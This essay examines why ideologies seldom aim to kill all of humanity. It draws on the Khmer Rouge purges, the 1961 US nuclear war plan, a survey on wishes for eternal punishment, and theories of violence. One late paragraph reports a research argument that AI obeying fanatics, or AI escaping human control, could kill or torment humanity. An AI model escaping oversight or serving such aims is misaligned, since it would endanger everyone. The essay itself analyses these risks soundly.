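An ideology aimed at some people can endanger everyone in at least two ways. Leaders can keep adding people to their list of enemies until hardly anyone is safe. The Khmer Rouge did this in Cambodia, although about three quarters of the population survived. People can also be so determined to defend their own side that they risk everyone's death. The American military estimated that its 1961 plan for nuclear war would kill about a fifth of humanity, including many people the planners had nothing against.

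### How the Khmer Rouge kept finding new enemies

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 after five years of civil war. They soon began killing officers and officials of the defeated government, whom any winning side might have seen as dangerous.

The Khmer Rouge also emptied the cities. Heuveline, in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, describes how they forced city dwellers to walk to the countryside immediately and without explanation. Food was running short, but he thinks the main motive was probably political. The Khmer Rouge called the evacuees "new people" and the existing rural population "base people". This made millions of people suspects only because they were in a city when it was emptied. Many were peasants themselves, because about two million refugees had fled the fighting to Phnom Penh. New people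 did harder work in worse conditions, and an author quoted by Cultural Survival wrote that they were "last on distribution lists, first on execution lists".

The regime also targeted ethnic minorities. It persecuted the Muslim Cham, expelled about 150,000 Vietnamese in 1975, and later killed nearly all the Vietnamese who had stayed. About half of the ethnic Chinese died, which Cultural Survival attributes to their living in cities rather than to their race. The historian Ben Kiernan gives racism a larger role. Green Left's *Apocalypse 1975-79*, a review of his book, describes a regime that insisted on racial purity and killed one category of "enemies" and "spies" after another.

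Eventually the Khmer Rouge turned on their own party. At S-21 prison, interrogators tortured party members until they confessed to working for the CIA or Vietnam and named their accomplices. In May 1978, after Vietnam had raided Cambodia and withdrawn, Pol Pot sent troops against the party's Eastern Zone, on the Vietnamese border. He suspected the zone's leaders of treason, and his propagandists said that people there had "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". The troops killed perhaps 100,000 people or more. Many of the victims were ethnic Khmer peasants and communists who had been on the winning side in 1975, so having the ancestry, class and politics that the regime favored no longer guaranteed safety.

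### How many Cambodians died

Nobody counted the dead at the time, and Cambodia held no full census between 1962 and 1998. Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, estimates that 7.89 million people were living there in April 1975, after the expulsion of the Vietnamese. At 1% annual growth, the population would have reached about 8.21 million by January 1979. Demographers put the actual number at about 6.36 million, which leaves 1.85 million missing. Adding up separate estimates for each community gives 1.67 million deaths. Kiernan concludes that 21% to 24% of the population died.

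Heuveline later estimated a wider range of 1.2 million to 2.8 million deaths, or 13% to 30% of the population (Medical Xpress, 2015). Even Pol Pot's own figure of 800,000, cited in Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror*, would be about a tenth of the population. According to Heuveline, most analysts attribute a third to a half of the deaths to executions and the rest to causes such as hunger, exhaustion and disease.

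The table shows how the risk differed between groups, some of which overlap. The figures for new people and base people come from Kiernan's 1996 history of the regime.

| Group | Share who died |
|---|---|
| Vietnamese who had stayed | Nearly all |
| Chinese | About 50% |
| Cham | 36% |
| All "new people" | 29% |
| All ethnic Khmer, the majority | 18.7% |
| All "base people" | 16% |

Estimates of how many Cham died depend heavily on the assumed starting population. Kiernan starts from 250,000. The historian Michael Vickery started from about 191,000 and estimated 11,000 deaths or more, while the researcher Ysa Osman starts from 700,000 and estimates over 500,000. Kiernan rejects Osman's starting number because earlier counts consistently put the Cham at about 3% of the population, not 10%. The Phnom Penh Post reports that a demographic survey for the Khmer Rouge tribunal also gave death rates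 of 36% for the Cham and 18.7% for the Khmer. These match Kiernan's figures so exactly that they are probably not an independent check.

One in six of the people the Khmer Rouge favoured died, a lower rate than among its declared enemies. Most of the dead were ethnic Khmer, because they were the large majority of Cambodia's population.

### Why the killing stopped short of everyone

Forced confessions can spread suspicion through a whole population. If every prisoner named two new people and the police arrested them both, the total starting from a single prisoner would exceed the population of Cambodia after 22 rounds. Competition within a movement can have a similar effect. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "purity spirals", in which members try to prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures, and anyone who hesitates becomes a suspect. The victims of Stalin's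 terror included loyal communists, and the Islamic State killed Muslims whom it considered insufficiently devout.

In practice a regime has to leave some people alive. Prisoners name many of the same suspects, which limits how many new people are accused, and the regime needs people to guard the prisoners, grow the rice and fight the war. The Khmer Rouge leaders also wanted a nation to rule. In May 1978 their radio station called on each Cambodian soldier to kill 30 Vietnamese. It said two million soldiers would be more than enough to kill all 50 million Vietnamese, and that six million Cambodians would remain even if all the soldiers died. The station was willing to lose a quarter of the country so that the rest would survive.

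These limits may have meant that the regime would never have killed everyone, but it still killed on an enormous scale. Its rule ended when the Vietnamese invasion reached Phnom Penh in January 1979. The regime's purge of supposed traitors in the Eastern Zone had helped to bring this about by giving officers there a reason to defect. Some escaped to Vietnam and returned with the invading army. Stalin avoided this fate by calling off his mass operations in November 1938, so a leader with enough control can also stop such a process.

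When a regime widens its definition of the enemy, everyone within its reach is in serious danger, but Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had only about 0.2% of the world's people. To threaten all of humanity this way, a regime would need to control most of the world or have weapons that could reach it.

### The American plan for nuclear war

In spring 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force, was advising the Pentagon on nuclear war. He drafted a question for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military commanders, about how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plan for general war. The White House sent it in President Kennedy's name. Ellsberg expected the Joint Chiefs to have no answer, but they replied within about a week. He then asked about the rest of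 the world. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls the following figures.

| Place | Expected deaths from American attacks |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 275 million within hours, rising to 325 million within six months |
| Eastern Europe | About 100 million |
| Western Europe | Up to 100 million from fallout, depending on the wind |
| Mostly neutral neighbours, such as Finland, Austria and India | At least 100 million from fallout |

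These add up to roughly 600 million people, when the world's population was about three billion. The total left out anyone killed by Soviet retaliation, as well as deaths from fire, which planners considered too hard to predict. Ellsberg thinks counting the fire deaths would have raised the figure to a billion or more.

These numbers rest mainly on Ellsberg's memory of a secret document, but an earlier official estimate makes them plausible. The Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms* reports that President Eisenhower heard in 1958 that a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people in the Soviet Union within a month. The 1961 figure also covered China, which had about three times as many people as the Soviet Union.

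The plan used the same list of targets whether the United States struck first, preempted an imminent Soviet attack or retaliated after one. It called for attacks on every large city in China even if China had nothing to do with the war, and it did not set aside any weapons as a reserve. According to Ellsberg, the Joint Chiefs thought such a war would most likely start with the United States using nuclear weapons first, after a conventional conflict over somewhere like West Berlin. He told Democracy Now! that if the Americans had been defending Western Europe, they were planning "to destroy the continent in order to save it".

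Eisenhower had also secretly authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington during a crisis. The admiral in charge of the Pacific had given his subordinates similar authority. Ellsberg found that the radio links between Washington and Hawaii, and those between Hawaii and the western Pacific, each failed about once a day on average. According to UMass Amherst, Kennedy kept Eisenhower's policy after learning of it.

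Ellsberg knew many of the planners, liked most of them and considered them conscientious and patriotic. They did not want Finns or Indians to die, and would have been glad to protect Berlin without killing anybody. The deaths in Soviet and Chinese cities would have been a means of deterring or defeating an enemy, and those in neutral countries a side effect that the planners had counted and accepted. Nobody needed to hate humanity, or even most of the people who would have died, to make these plans.

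### Smoke and starvation

Everyone involved in 1961 also underestimated the danger. Scientists did not calculate until 1982 and 1983 that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight around the world and ruin harvests, an effect they called nuclear winter. Ellsberg writes in *Omnicide*, an extract from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, that the plans of the early 1960s would have starved nearly all of the three billion people then living, though he does not think the war would have killed everyone. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere and how long it would stay there, so his claim that nearly everyone would have starved is less certain than he makes it sound.

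But the mistake matters even if the true figure is much lower. The planners had prepared to kill hundreds of millions of people without knowing they might be risking billions. Estimates of a weapon's harm are uncertain, so people who accept a limited catastrophe may get a far larger one.

### "Better dead than red"

American anti-communists expressed one attitude to this risk in the slogan "better dead than red". Some opponents of nuclear weapons reversed it, saying they would rather be red than dead. In *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* (1958), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers made a more serious case for the anti-communist position. He argued that it might be right to risk destroying life itself with the bomb to avoid totalitarian rule, which threatened everything that made life worth living.

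A person can reasonably choose to die rather than live under a dictatorship, but somebody who applies the slogan to nuclear war is also choosing for people in neutral countries, for children and for the people already living under communism, most of whom evidently preferred to stay alive. The Soviet Union's people could build a different life after it collapsed in 1991, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Undheim, Edwards and colleagues warn in *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* that people can easily confuse the end of their own way of life with the end of the world.

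Supporters of deterrence can answer that the aim was to avoid both nuclear war and communist rule. If the threat of nuclear war kept Soviet troops out of Western Europe, it protected both lives and freedom. The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, which is some evidence for this view, though luck may also have played a large part. But a threat works best when the enemy believes it, so each side built a system that would really carry out the attack, and such a system can fail. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be about 40%.

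This danger is hard to blame on one ideology. Ellsberg notes that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders set out to match the American arsenal, in the name of beliefs opposed to America's. Rivalry between armed states may explain more of the danger than either doctrine does. But ideology also contributed, because leaders who believed that defeat would destroy everything of value had a reason to accept risks they would never have taken over a border dispute.

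### Who is more dangerous?

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argued in a 2021 article that a few powerful institutions, which he called "agents of doom", endanger humanity far more than people who want it to end. CSER quotes him as saying that the danger from nuclear weapons, climate change or new technology always comes from "secretive, unchecked, power". In *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, published in the Burlington Gazette, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

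FJehn gives figures that support this argument. The United States and Russia have almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Six countries hold 80% of fossil fuel reserves. The people in charge of these weapons and reserves do not want a catastrophe, but they compete with rivals and often profit while everyone shares the risk.

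Kemp's argument works best for nuclear weapons, which only governments have built and only a few people can launch. It works less well for climate change. Oil companies have misled the public about global warming, but billions of customers burn the fuel they sell, and a warmer world is much less likely than a nuclear war to kill most people quickly. Grouping these institutions together shows that they are all powerful and poorly overseen, but gives little indication of how likely each is to cause an extinction-scale disaster.

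Torres replies that we need to study both the powerful institutions Kemp discusses and people who want to destroy the world. The case for studying the second group depends on whether dangerous technology spreads. Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have access to a "doomsday button". If each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade is more than 99% (1 − 0.99^500). With nine buttons, one for each country that has nuclear weapons today, the chance would be about 9%.

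This calculation also supports Kemp, because none of the 500 people wants to press the button. The number of people with access and how careful they are can matter more than their beliefs. Malice adds to the danger if someone who would press it on purpose gets access, but that person would probably need an institution to build the button first. FJehn thinks a new weapon of this kind is much more likely to come from an AI company, a biosecurity laboratory or a defence firm than from an amateur working alone. Limiting what powerful institutions build would therefore reduce the risk of both accidental and deliberate use, at least for technology that only they can develop.

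The evidence currently favours Kemp. Governments already have weapons that could kill a large part of humanity, while the groups that have wanted to do so have lacked the means. Torres is right that this could change.

### How many people would create hell?

The danger from powerful institutions also depends on what the people who control them want to do to their enemies. Some may want something worse than death. David Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They asked whether people should create hell if there were none, "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever", whether the world should have a system that makes "deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether the participants would create such a system if they could.

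The main results count only people who also chose "forever" from a list of durations starting with "not at all" and moved a slider to at least 1% when asked what share of humanity deserves such pain. The table shows the percentage of people who met all three conditions.

| Statement they agreed with | US, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
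| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Over half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity, or more than 80 million people, deserve eternal pain, and a quarter put the share at 7% or more. Many people evidently consider "evil people" a very large group, not just a handful of tyrants. The survey had no question about whom they had in mind, so its results don't show whether they would include all the followers of another religion or party.

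The results come from only 1,084 of the original participants, about 35%. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave contradictory answers, such as estimates of how many people deserve extremely happy lives and how many deserve eternal pain that added up to more than 110%. This last check should have caught people who chose the highest answer every time. Results were similar but slightly less punitive among the 748 people who met stricter criteria.

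Even so, the comparison between countries is weak. Only 13% of the people recruited in Pakistan passed the checks. Of those who passed, 51% wanted to create hell, but only 10.5% also gave both of the other answers, which means that many had either misunderstood the questions or not thought about them much. The researchers used different recruitment companies in different countries, and the samples were not nationally representative. They also suspect that some participants rushed and thought they were only being asked whether they disliked evil people. The results are better evidence that the wish for eternal punishment exists in several cultures than of how common it is in any of them, and they are even weaker evidence of how many people would carry it out.

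Althaus and his co-authors fear that powerful AI could make such wishes achievable, and argue that AI that obeys fanatics may be worse than AI that escapes human control. An AI out of control might kill everyone, but fanatics with an obedient one could keep their enemies alive and in pain indefinitely, and make their own rule permanent. One objection is that fanatics are unlikely to control the most advanced AI. The researchers themselves estimate that the three countries clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) have about 0.5% of the world's economic output. They reply that fanatics could steal the technology or seize power in a country that has it. That possibility does not make their scenario as likely as a loss of control, which could also happen to well-intentioned developers. Their argument is more convincing about how terrible the outcome would be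 than about which danger deserves more attention.

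## What does the pattern say about the sources of human violence?

Doctrines calling for everyone's death appeal to very few violent people, which is evidence against hatred of humanity as a main source of mass killing. The pattern fits better with theories in which people kill rivals or act out of duty to their own group. But a doctrine against everyone would struggle to recruit and organise followers even if many people privately liked it, so its rarity is weaker evidence about motives than it seems.

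### Five theories and their predictions

| Source of violence | Likely targets | Who benefits | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inborn drive to destroy | Whoever is within reach | Nobody, apart from the killer's own relief | No obvious limit |
| Coalitions that kill when it is safe | Outnumbered members of rival groups | The killers' group | A few victims at a time |
| Conflict over resources and security | People who hold something valuable or might become dangerous | The winning side | Enough to win or to remove the danger |
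| Moral duty to one's group | Enemies, wrongdoers and traitors | The group or its god | As many as the duty seems to require |
| Misanthropy or despair | Anyone, often including the killer | Nobody, or supposedly the victims | As many as one person can kill |

Only the explanations in the first and last rows would lead us to expect many doctrines that target all of humanity. In the other three, the killing is supposed to bring land, safety or honour, and someone has to survive to enjoy it.

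### A drive to destroy

In 1932 the League of Nations invited Albert Einstein to discuss any problem with anyone he chose, and he asked Sigmund Freud how to free humanity from war. Einstein understood how a small clique that profited from war might control the schools and the press. But he could not see why ordinary people responded so eagerly that they gave up their lives, unless they had "a lust for hatred and destruction" in them. Freud agreed in *Why War?* (Einstein and Freud, 1932).

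Freud thought every living thing has a death instinct that pushes it back towards lifeless matter. When a creature turns this instinct outwards, it attacks others instead of destroying itself. In his view, the instinct almost never acts alone. When a nation is called to war, its people respond from noble and base motives at once, and he suspected that ideals had often hidden the wish to destroy.

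If ideals were only an excuse for killing, the most useful ideal would be the one that permitted the most killing. That would be a doctrine directed against all of humanity, yet hardly anybody has adopted one. Freud could answer that a second instinct, Eros, binds people to their companions and leaves outsiders as the natural victims. He noted that hatred of outsiders helped to hold the Bolsheviks together. But in this version the destructive instinct explains only why people kill at all, while their ties to their group determine whom they kill. Freud also believed that people can turn aggression inwards, where it becomes conscience. His theory can therefore account for gentle people as easily as for murderers, and it is hard to think of a pattern that would count against it.

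The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed a version that is easier to test. He argued in *On Aggression* (1963) that fighting within a species is useful because it spreads animals across territory and protects their young. He also thought the urge to fight builds up without provocation and has to be released. Slater's review *On Aggression* (1967) repeats Lorenz's example of an aquarium keeper who removes all the other fish so that a mated pair can breed in peace. A few days later the keeper finds the female torn to pieces. If another pair lives behind a glass partition, each fish threatens its neighbours and leaves its mate alone.

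Lorenz thought that in humans the same urge can become "militant enthusiasm", with which a group defends its customs against a group that doesn't share them. In *On Aggression. Militant Enthusiasm Part One* (2016), an extract from his book, he claims that some young people need so badly to fight for a cause alongside close companions that the cause itself hardly matters. This correctly predicts violence between groups. But if the cause hardly mattered, human extinction should attract as many young people as a nation or a revolution does. The Swedish boys who stabbed strangers to belong to an online network fit Lorenz's description well, but no large movement has formed around such a cause.

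Research has given little support to the idea that aggression builds up until it finds an outlet. Scott (1968), in *That Old-Time Aggression*, objected that Lorenz treated spontaneous aggression as self-evident, when a physiologist would want evidence of the bodily changes that produce it. Lorenz recommended sport as an outlet, and many people still believe that hitting something gets rid of anger. Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants and found that calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation clearly reduced anger and aggression. Punching or kicking an object neither reduced nor increased anger, according to VCU Magazine. These studies are about individual anger, which may have little to do with why armies massacre civilians. Leader Maynard offers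 a better reason to doubt that the theory explains mass killing, pointing out that an innate urge to destroy should produce mass killing in almost every war or social collapse, yet most occur without it.

### Killing when it is safe

Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups without any doctrine. Wrangham, in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, notes that wolves do so too, and explains such killing by an imbalance of power. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, describe how chimpanzees defend a group territory but move around in parties of changing size, so a large party sometimes meets a lone neighbour. Killing that neighbour weakens the rival group in later disputes, and the worst wounds researchers had seen on the attackers were scratches. Of 33 recorded victims, 14 were adult males and 17 were infants.

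Killing neighbours can increase the number of offspring that survive. The Ngogo chimpanzees of Uganda killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, then expanded their territory by 22% into some of those groups' land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit had not become more plentiful in the forest, so the most likely causes are the new land and the weaker neighbours. However, this was a single expansion by one unusually large community, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happened in human evolution.

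The Ngogo chimpanzee community later split permanently in two after decades of stable bonds, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026) dates the first signs of polarisation to 2015 and the emergence of two separate groups to 2018. Over the next seven years, one group attacked the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The victims' long shared history with their attackers did not protect them once they belonged to another group.

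This theory predicts that killers will choose victims who can't fight back and will want their own group to survive, and both are true of most mass killings. It is much less able to explain the scale of the killing. A party of chimpanzees gains from killing an isolated rival, but it has no reason to hunt down others that pose no threat, or to accept heavy losses in doing so. The Khmer Rouge proposed such losses when their radio station offered to sacrifice two million Cambodian soldiers. Wrangham and Glowacki attribute self-sacrifice in human war to rewards, punishments and coercion that vary between cultures, and say that wars fought by soldiers under orders have no known equivalent in other animals. For the largest killings, their theory therefore depends on the institutions and beliefs that the rival theories try to explain.

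Chimpanzees may also be a misleading guide to humans. Bonobos are just as closely related to us and often spend long periods with members of other groups, although *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes an exception. When Wrangham and Glowacki wrote, nobody had reported a friendly meeting between two chimpanzee communities. Human groups, by contrast, trade, feast together and intermarry, as neighbouring bands on the Andaman Islands often did in the nineteenth century.

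### Why rivals who could bargain still fight

People can kill over land, money or safety without hating anybody. But war destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so rivals should usually be able to agree on a division and avoid these losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can choose war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, the $50 it would win on average minus the $20 cost. Any division that gives each side more than $30 would leave both better off than fighting.

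Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, Japan's leaders had a better idea than Russia's of how well the Japanese army would fight. They couldn't just announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they expected to win might have ruined the plan.

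The other reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose, in the dispute over $100, that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side. No division can give both sides $55, so any deal leaves at least one side with a reason to break it. A side that is growing stronger creates a similar problem, because it can't guarantee that it won't demand more later.

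Fearon wrote about wars between states, but the problem of trust can also arise between a government and a minority. A minority cannot prove that it will never help an invader, and children cannot make binding promises about what they will do as adults. Himmler used a paranoid version of this reasoning when he justified killing Jewish children by claiming that they would grow up to take revenge.

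On this theory, nobody would try to kill everyone, because they would die too and could not use the $100 they won. The theory is bad at explaining why people who cannot resist are massacred. Suppose a government is certain to defeat a minority, and fighting would still cost each side $20. War is worth $80 to the government and minus $20 to the minority, so the minority would rather hand over the entire $100 than fight. A government that only wanted land or wealth could get nearly all of it by threats. If it kills anyway, its leaders presumably think the victims would remain dangerous even after giving up everything. If the victims are harmless, that belief needs another explanation. Fearon also deliberately left out leaders who are irrational and leaders who let others bear the costs of war, and both kinds have organised mass killings.

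### Duty to the group

A sense of duty can make people kill even when they gain nothing personally. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham uses "groupishness" to mean the tendency to help members of one's own group more than self-interest seems to explain. He discusses the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory that the moral side of this tendency evolved as groups became efficient at executing their own antisocial members. If Boehm was right, killing for moral reasons may have begun inside the group.

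A theory based on duty predicts that killers will target traitors as well as outsiders, and will say they are acting for their own people. The Hutu Ten Commandments, Stalin's order and Himmler's speeches fit this theory better than any of the others. The theory also explains how killers can think of themselves as decent.

But duty to a group can't explain mass killing by itself, because nearly everyone feels it and very few people kill for it. Brewer's research also found that loyalty to one's own group need not involve hostility to others. The theory has to be combined with the other explanations, especially a crisis that makes outsiders seem dangerous.

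It also matters that the duty is to a group. Moral conviction can lead to doctrines against everyone, such as negative utilitarianism and efilism. Efilists are often as sincere as any nationalist, but they have no particular people to fight for, and their doctrine has attracted far fewer killers. This suggests that loyalty to a group makes moral certainty more likely to lead to killing, either by motivating people more strongly or by making them easier to organise.

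### Misanthropy and despair

Some people seem to hate human beings in general, and Kallenborn and Ackerman compare the most extreme cases to murder-suicide on the largest possible scale. Attackers with this motive would likely act alone, choose victims they have no particular quarrel with and often die themselves. A few recent attacks fit that description, although many of the attackers had other motives too.

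Misanthropy explains mass killing poorly because the deadliest campaigns depend on organisations that have little use for misanthropes. Leader Maynard reports that armies, secret police forces and insurgent groups sometimes try hard to keep out psychopaths, sadists and people consumed by hatred. Commanders and comrades cannot rely on someone who hates everyone, including them.

Misanthropy also need not lead to violence. Schopenhauer had a very low opinion of humanity, but he recommended chastity. Many people disgusted by what humans do still hope we will improve. Lorenz (1963), in *On the Virtue of Scientific Humility*, called the human species dangerous and disagreeable at its present stage, but he rejected misanthropy and thought something better might evolve from us.

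### Why doctrines against everyone might fail anyway

Doctrines that target all of humanity could be rare even if many people hated the human race. Most violent movements offer recruits something in return for the risk, such as land, revenge, status, a safer country for their children or a place in heaven. A movement for human extinction can offer companionship and a sense of being right, but no future in which its members or their families are better off. If people join movements partly for what they can get, a movement for extinction will stay small.

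Its sympathisers would also have trouble finding each other. If one adult in a million wanted everybody dead, there would be roughly 6,000 such people worldwide, but a city with a million adults would have only one on average. The internet makes it easier for them to meet, but also for the police to find them. Kallenborn and Ackerman think the usual personal reasons for joining a violent group, such as family loyalty, romance or thrill-seeking, would rarely persuade anyone to accept the end of the world.

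Large-scale killing also requires people to trust and obey one another for months or years. Hitler's last weeks suggest how much a leader's power depends on his followers caring about some group of people. On 19 March 1945 he ordered the destruction of everything in Germany that the enemy might use, including transport, industry and food supplies. According to his armaments minister, Albert Speer, Hitler said there was no need to preserve what the German people would need to survive, because they had proved the weaker nation. Men who had helped him devastate other countries were much less willing to help him ruin their own, and Speer and many local officials obstructed the order. Speer had good reason to exaggerate his own part after the war, but most of the destruction did not happen.

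A further problem for a movement that wants to kill all humans is that its targets must eventually include its own members. They can see that success would mean the death of their friends and children, and anyone who has second thoughts can go to the police. A leader can avoid this problem by promising that the faithful will survive. This may partly explain why Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E., the violent groups that came closest to targeting everyone, both expected to survive. A doctrine that calls for killing everyone may change to spare a chosen few once it begins to attract ambitious followers.

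Finally, such movements may disappear before anyone notices them. Members who kill themselves cannot recruit, and members who have no children cannot raise new believers. If people stay in a childless movement of 1,000 for 40 years on average, it needs 25 converts a year to keep its size. The Shakers, a celibate Christian group in the United States, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a few. But childless groups can last if they keep drawing recruits from the families around them, as Catholic monks and nuns have for well over a thousand years. Early self-destruction therefore explains why there are no old extinctionist movements better than it explains why so few people have ever started one.

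### How much the pattern proves

Some invented numbers illustrate how much these obstacles can weaken the evidence. Suppose we start out thinking that mass killing is equally likely to come mainly from hatred of humanity or mainly from hostility towards particular groups. If the pattern we see had a 10% chance of arising under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, the second would become nine times as likely as the first. But a doctrine against everyone might usually fail even if many people hated humanity. If that raised the pattern's chance under the first theory to 60%, the second would be only one and a half times as likely.

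The case against the first theory is stronger than this because some of the evidence doesn't depend on recruitment. People answering an anonymous survey don't have to join anything, yet fewer of them seem to welcome human extinction than want particular people to suffer or die. The gap is far smaller in surveys than in death tolls, so recruitment and organisation probably explain much of the difference in deaths, and a difference in what people want explains some of the rest.

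The behaviour of rulers who already had armies is even better evidence. Regimes that had killed millions could have also killed people they had no quarrel with, but they generally made some effort to protect those people. The Nazis murdered Jewish children but took Slavic children who looked German and raised them as Germans. The Khmer Rouge treated "base people" better than "new people". Hatred of all humans would not explain these distinctions. Rulers depended on their soldiers' loyalty, as Hitler discovered, so they were never completely free to choose whom to kill. But there is little sign that most of them wanted to kill everyone and held back only because their soldiers would have refused.

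The evidence therefore counts against hatred of humanity as a main source of mass killing, though it may well motivate some attacks by individuals. Rivalry, fear and duty to a group each explain part of the pattern, and they explain it best together. Conflict gives leaders a reason to fight, and an ideology defines which civilians belong to the enemy. People who will gain nothing then take part out of duty.

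Someone can wish humanity no harm without valuing it as a whole or caring much about most people. Many participants in the surveys on human extinction were indifferent to it. The theories that fit the pattern best also imply that people have few reasons to care about strangers who are neither allies nor rivals.

### Would a common human identity end violence?

In his letter to Einstein, Freud doubted that people who kill for their group would stop if the group were enlarged to include everyone. He wrote that the ancient Greeks' sense of being one people had made their wars with each other less brutal, but it had not stopped Greek cities from fighting or from allying with Persia against other Greeks. Christian rulers in the Renaissance had likewise asked the Ottoman sultan for help against fellow Christians.

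The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio have studied the idea experimentally since the 1980s. In an early experiment, they and their colleagues formed small groups of students and then brought the groups together in pairs. They used the seating and a new shared name to make some pairs feel like a single group. Students in these merged groups showed less bias, mainly because they came to like the former outsiders more. Gaertner and Dovidio call their theory the common in-group identity model.

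Field experiments have found similar effects. In 2001 Jason Nier and his colleagues reported that white fans at an American university football match were more willing to answer a Black interviewer's questions if the interviewer wore their own team's hat. In England, Mark Levine and his colleagues had Manchester United supporters walk past a jogger who fell and seemed to hurt his ankle. Among supporters who first answered questions about their love of United, roughly 90% helped a jogger in a United shirt, but only about 30% helped one in the shirt of United's rival Liverpool. When the researchers asked other United supporters about being football fans in general, roughly 70% helped the jogger in the Liverpool shirt.

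Levine's second experiment also shows that a wider identity can still exclude people. It included Liverpool fans, but only about 20% of the participants helped a jogger in a plain shirt, who did not appear to be a football fan. Each condition had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little.

People can exclude their enemies even from humanity by denying that they are fully human. The Taiping rebels believed that all people were brothers, yet they massacred the Manchus as demons. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a state claiming to fight for humanity can treat its enemy as less than human and so wage an especially inhuman war. He had his own reasons for disliking appeals to humanity, but he was right about the danger. In 1999, Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel described how people who share a larger identity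 with other groups can assume that their own group best represents it. People may make the same assumption about humanity and then see everyone outside their group as defective human beings.

A feeling of unity can also leave an unfair situation unchanged. In an experiment published in 2009, Tamar Saguy and her colleagues gave one group of students the power to divide course credits between itself and another group. After the two groups had talked about their similarities, the weaker group expected a fair share. Compared with stronger groups that had discussed differences, the stronger group liked the other group more but favoured itself just as much.

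It is also uncertain how well results like these hold up outside short experiments. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and her colleagues reviewed 418 experiments, published between 2007 and 2019, that tested shared identity and many other methods of reducing prejudice. Few of the experiments followed people for long. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that journals had published too many small studies that found large effects by chance.

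Sam McFarland and his colleagues measured how strongly people already identify with everyone. Their 2012 scale has nine questions, such as how close people feel to their community, their country and all humans everywhere. Americans who scored high on identification with all humanity knew more about humanitarian problems, were more willing to give to international relief, and valued the lives of Afghans and Americans more equally. These links held after the researchers accounted for empathy and ethnocentrism, so the scale seems to measure more than kindness or a lack of prejudice.

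Other teams have since replicated parts of this. Katarzyna Hamer and her colleagues tested the scale in five countries and found two related components, a bond with humanity and a concern for it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and his colleagues surveyed 2,537 people in 80 countries. Identification with all humanity was the most consistent predictor of how far people followed health advice and said they would help strangers. But almost all of this research is correlational, so it may be that people who already care about foreigners describe themselves as citizens of the world. None of these studies tested whether a high score would stop someone from taking part in a massacre.

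Interviews with people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust come closer to such a test. The political scientist Kristen Monroe found that rescuers often spoke of a humanity they shared with the people they hid. Samuel and Pearl Oliner, who interviewed about 400 rescuers for a 1988 book, found more varied motives. Just over half first acted because of the expectations of a group or a person they respected, such as a church, a resistance network or a priest. More than a third responded mainly to the suffering of a particular person, and only about one in ten acted mainly on a general principle. The rescuers gave these accounts decades later, so their memories may have changed. But if the Oliners' figures are roughly right, loyalty to a group led more people to their first rescue than a belief in universal justice did.
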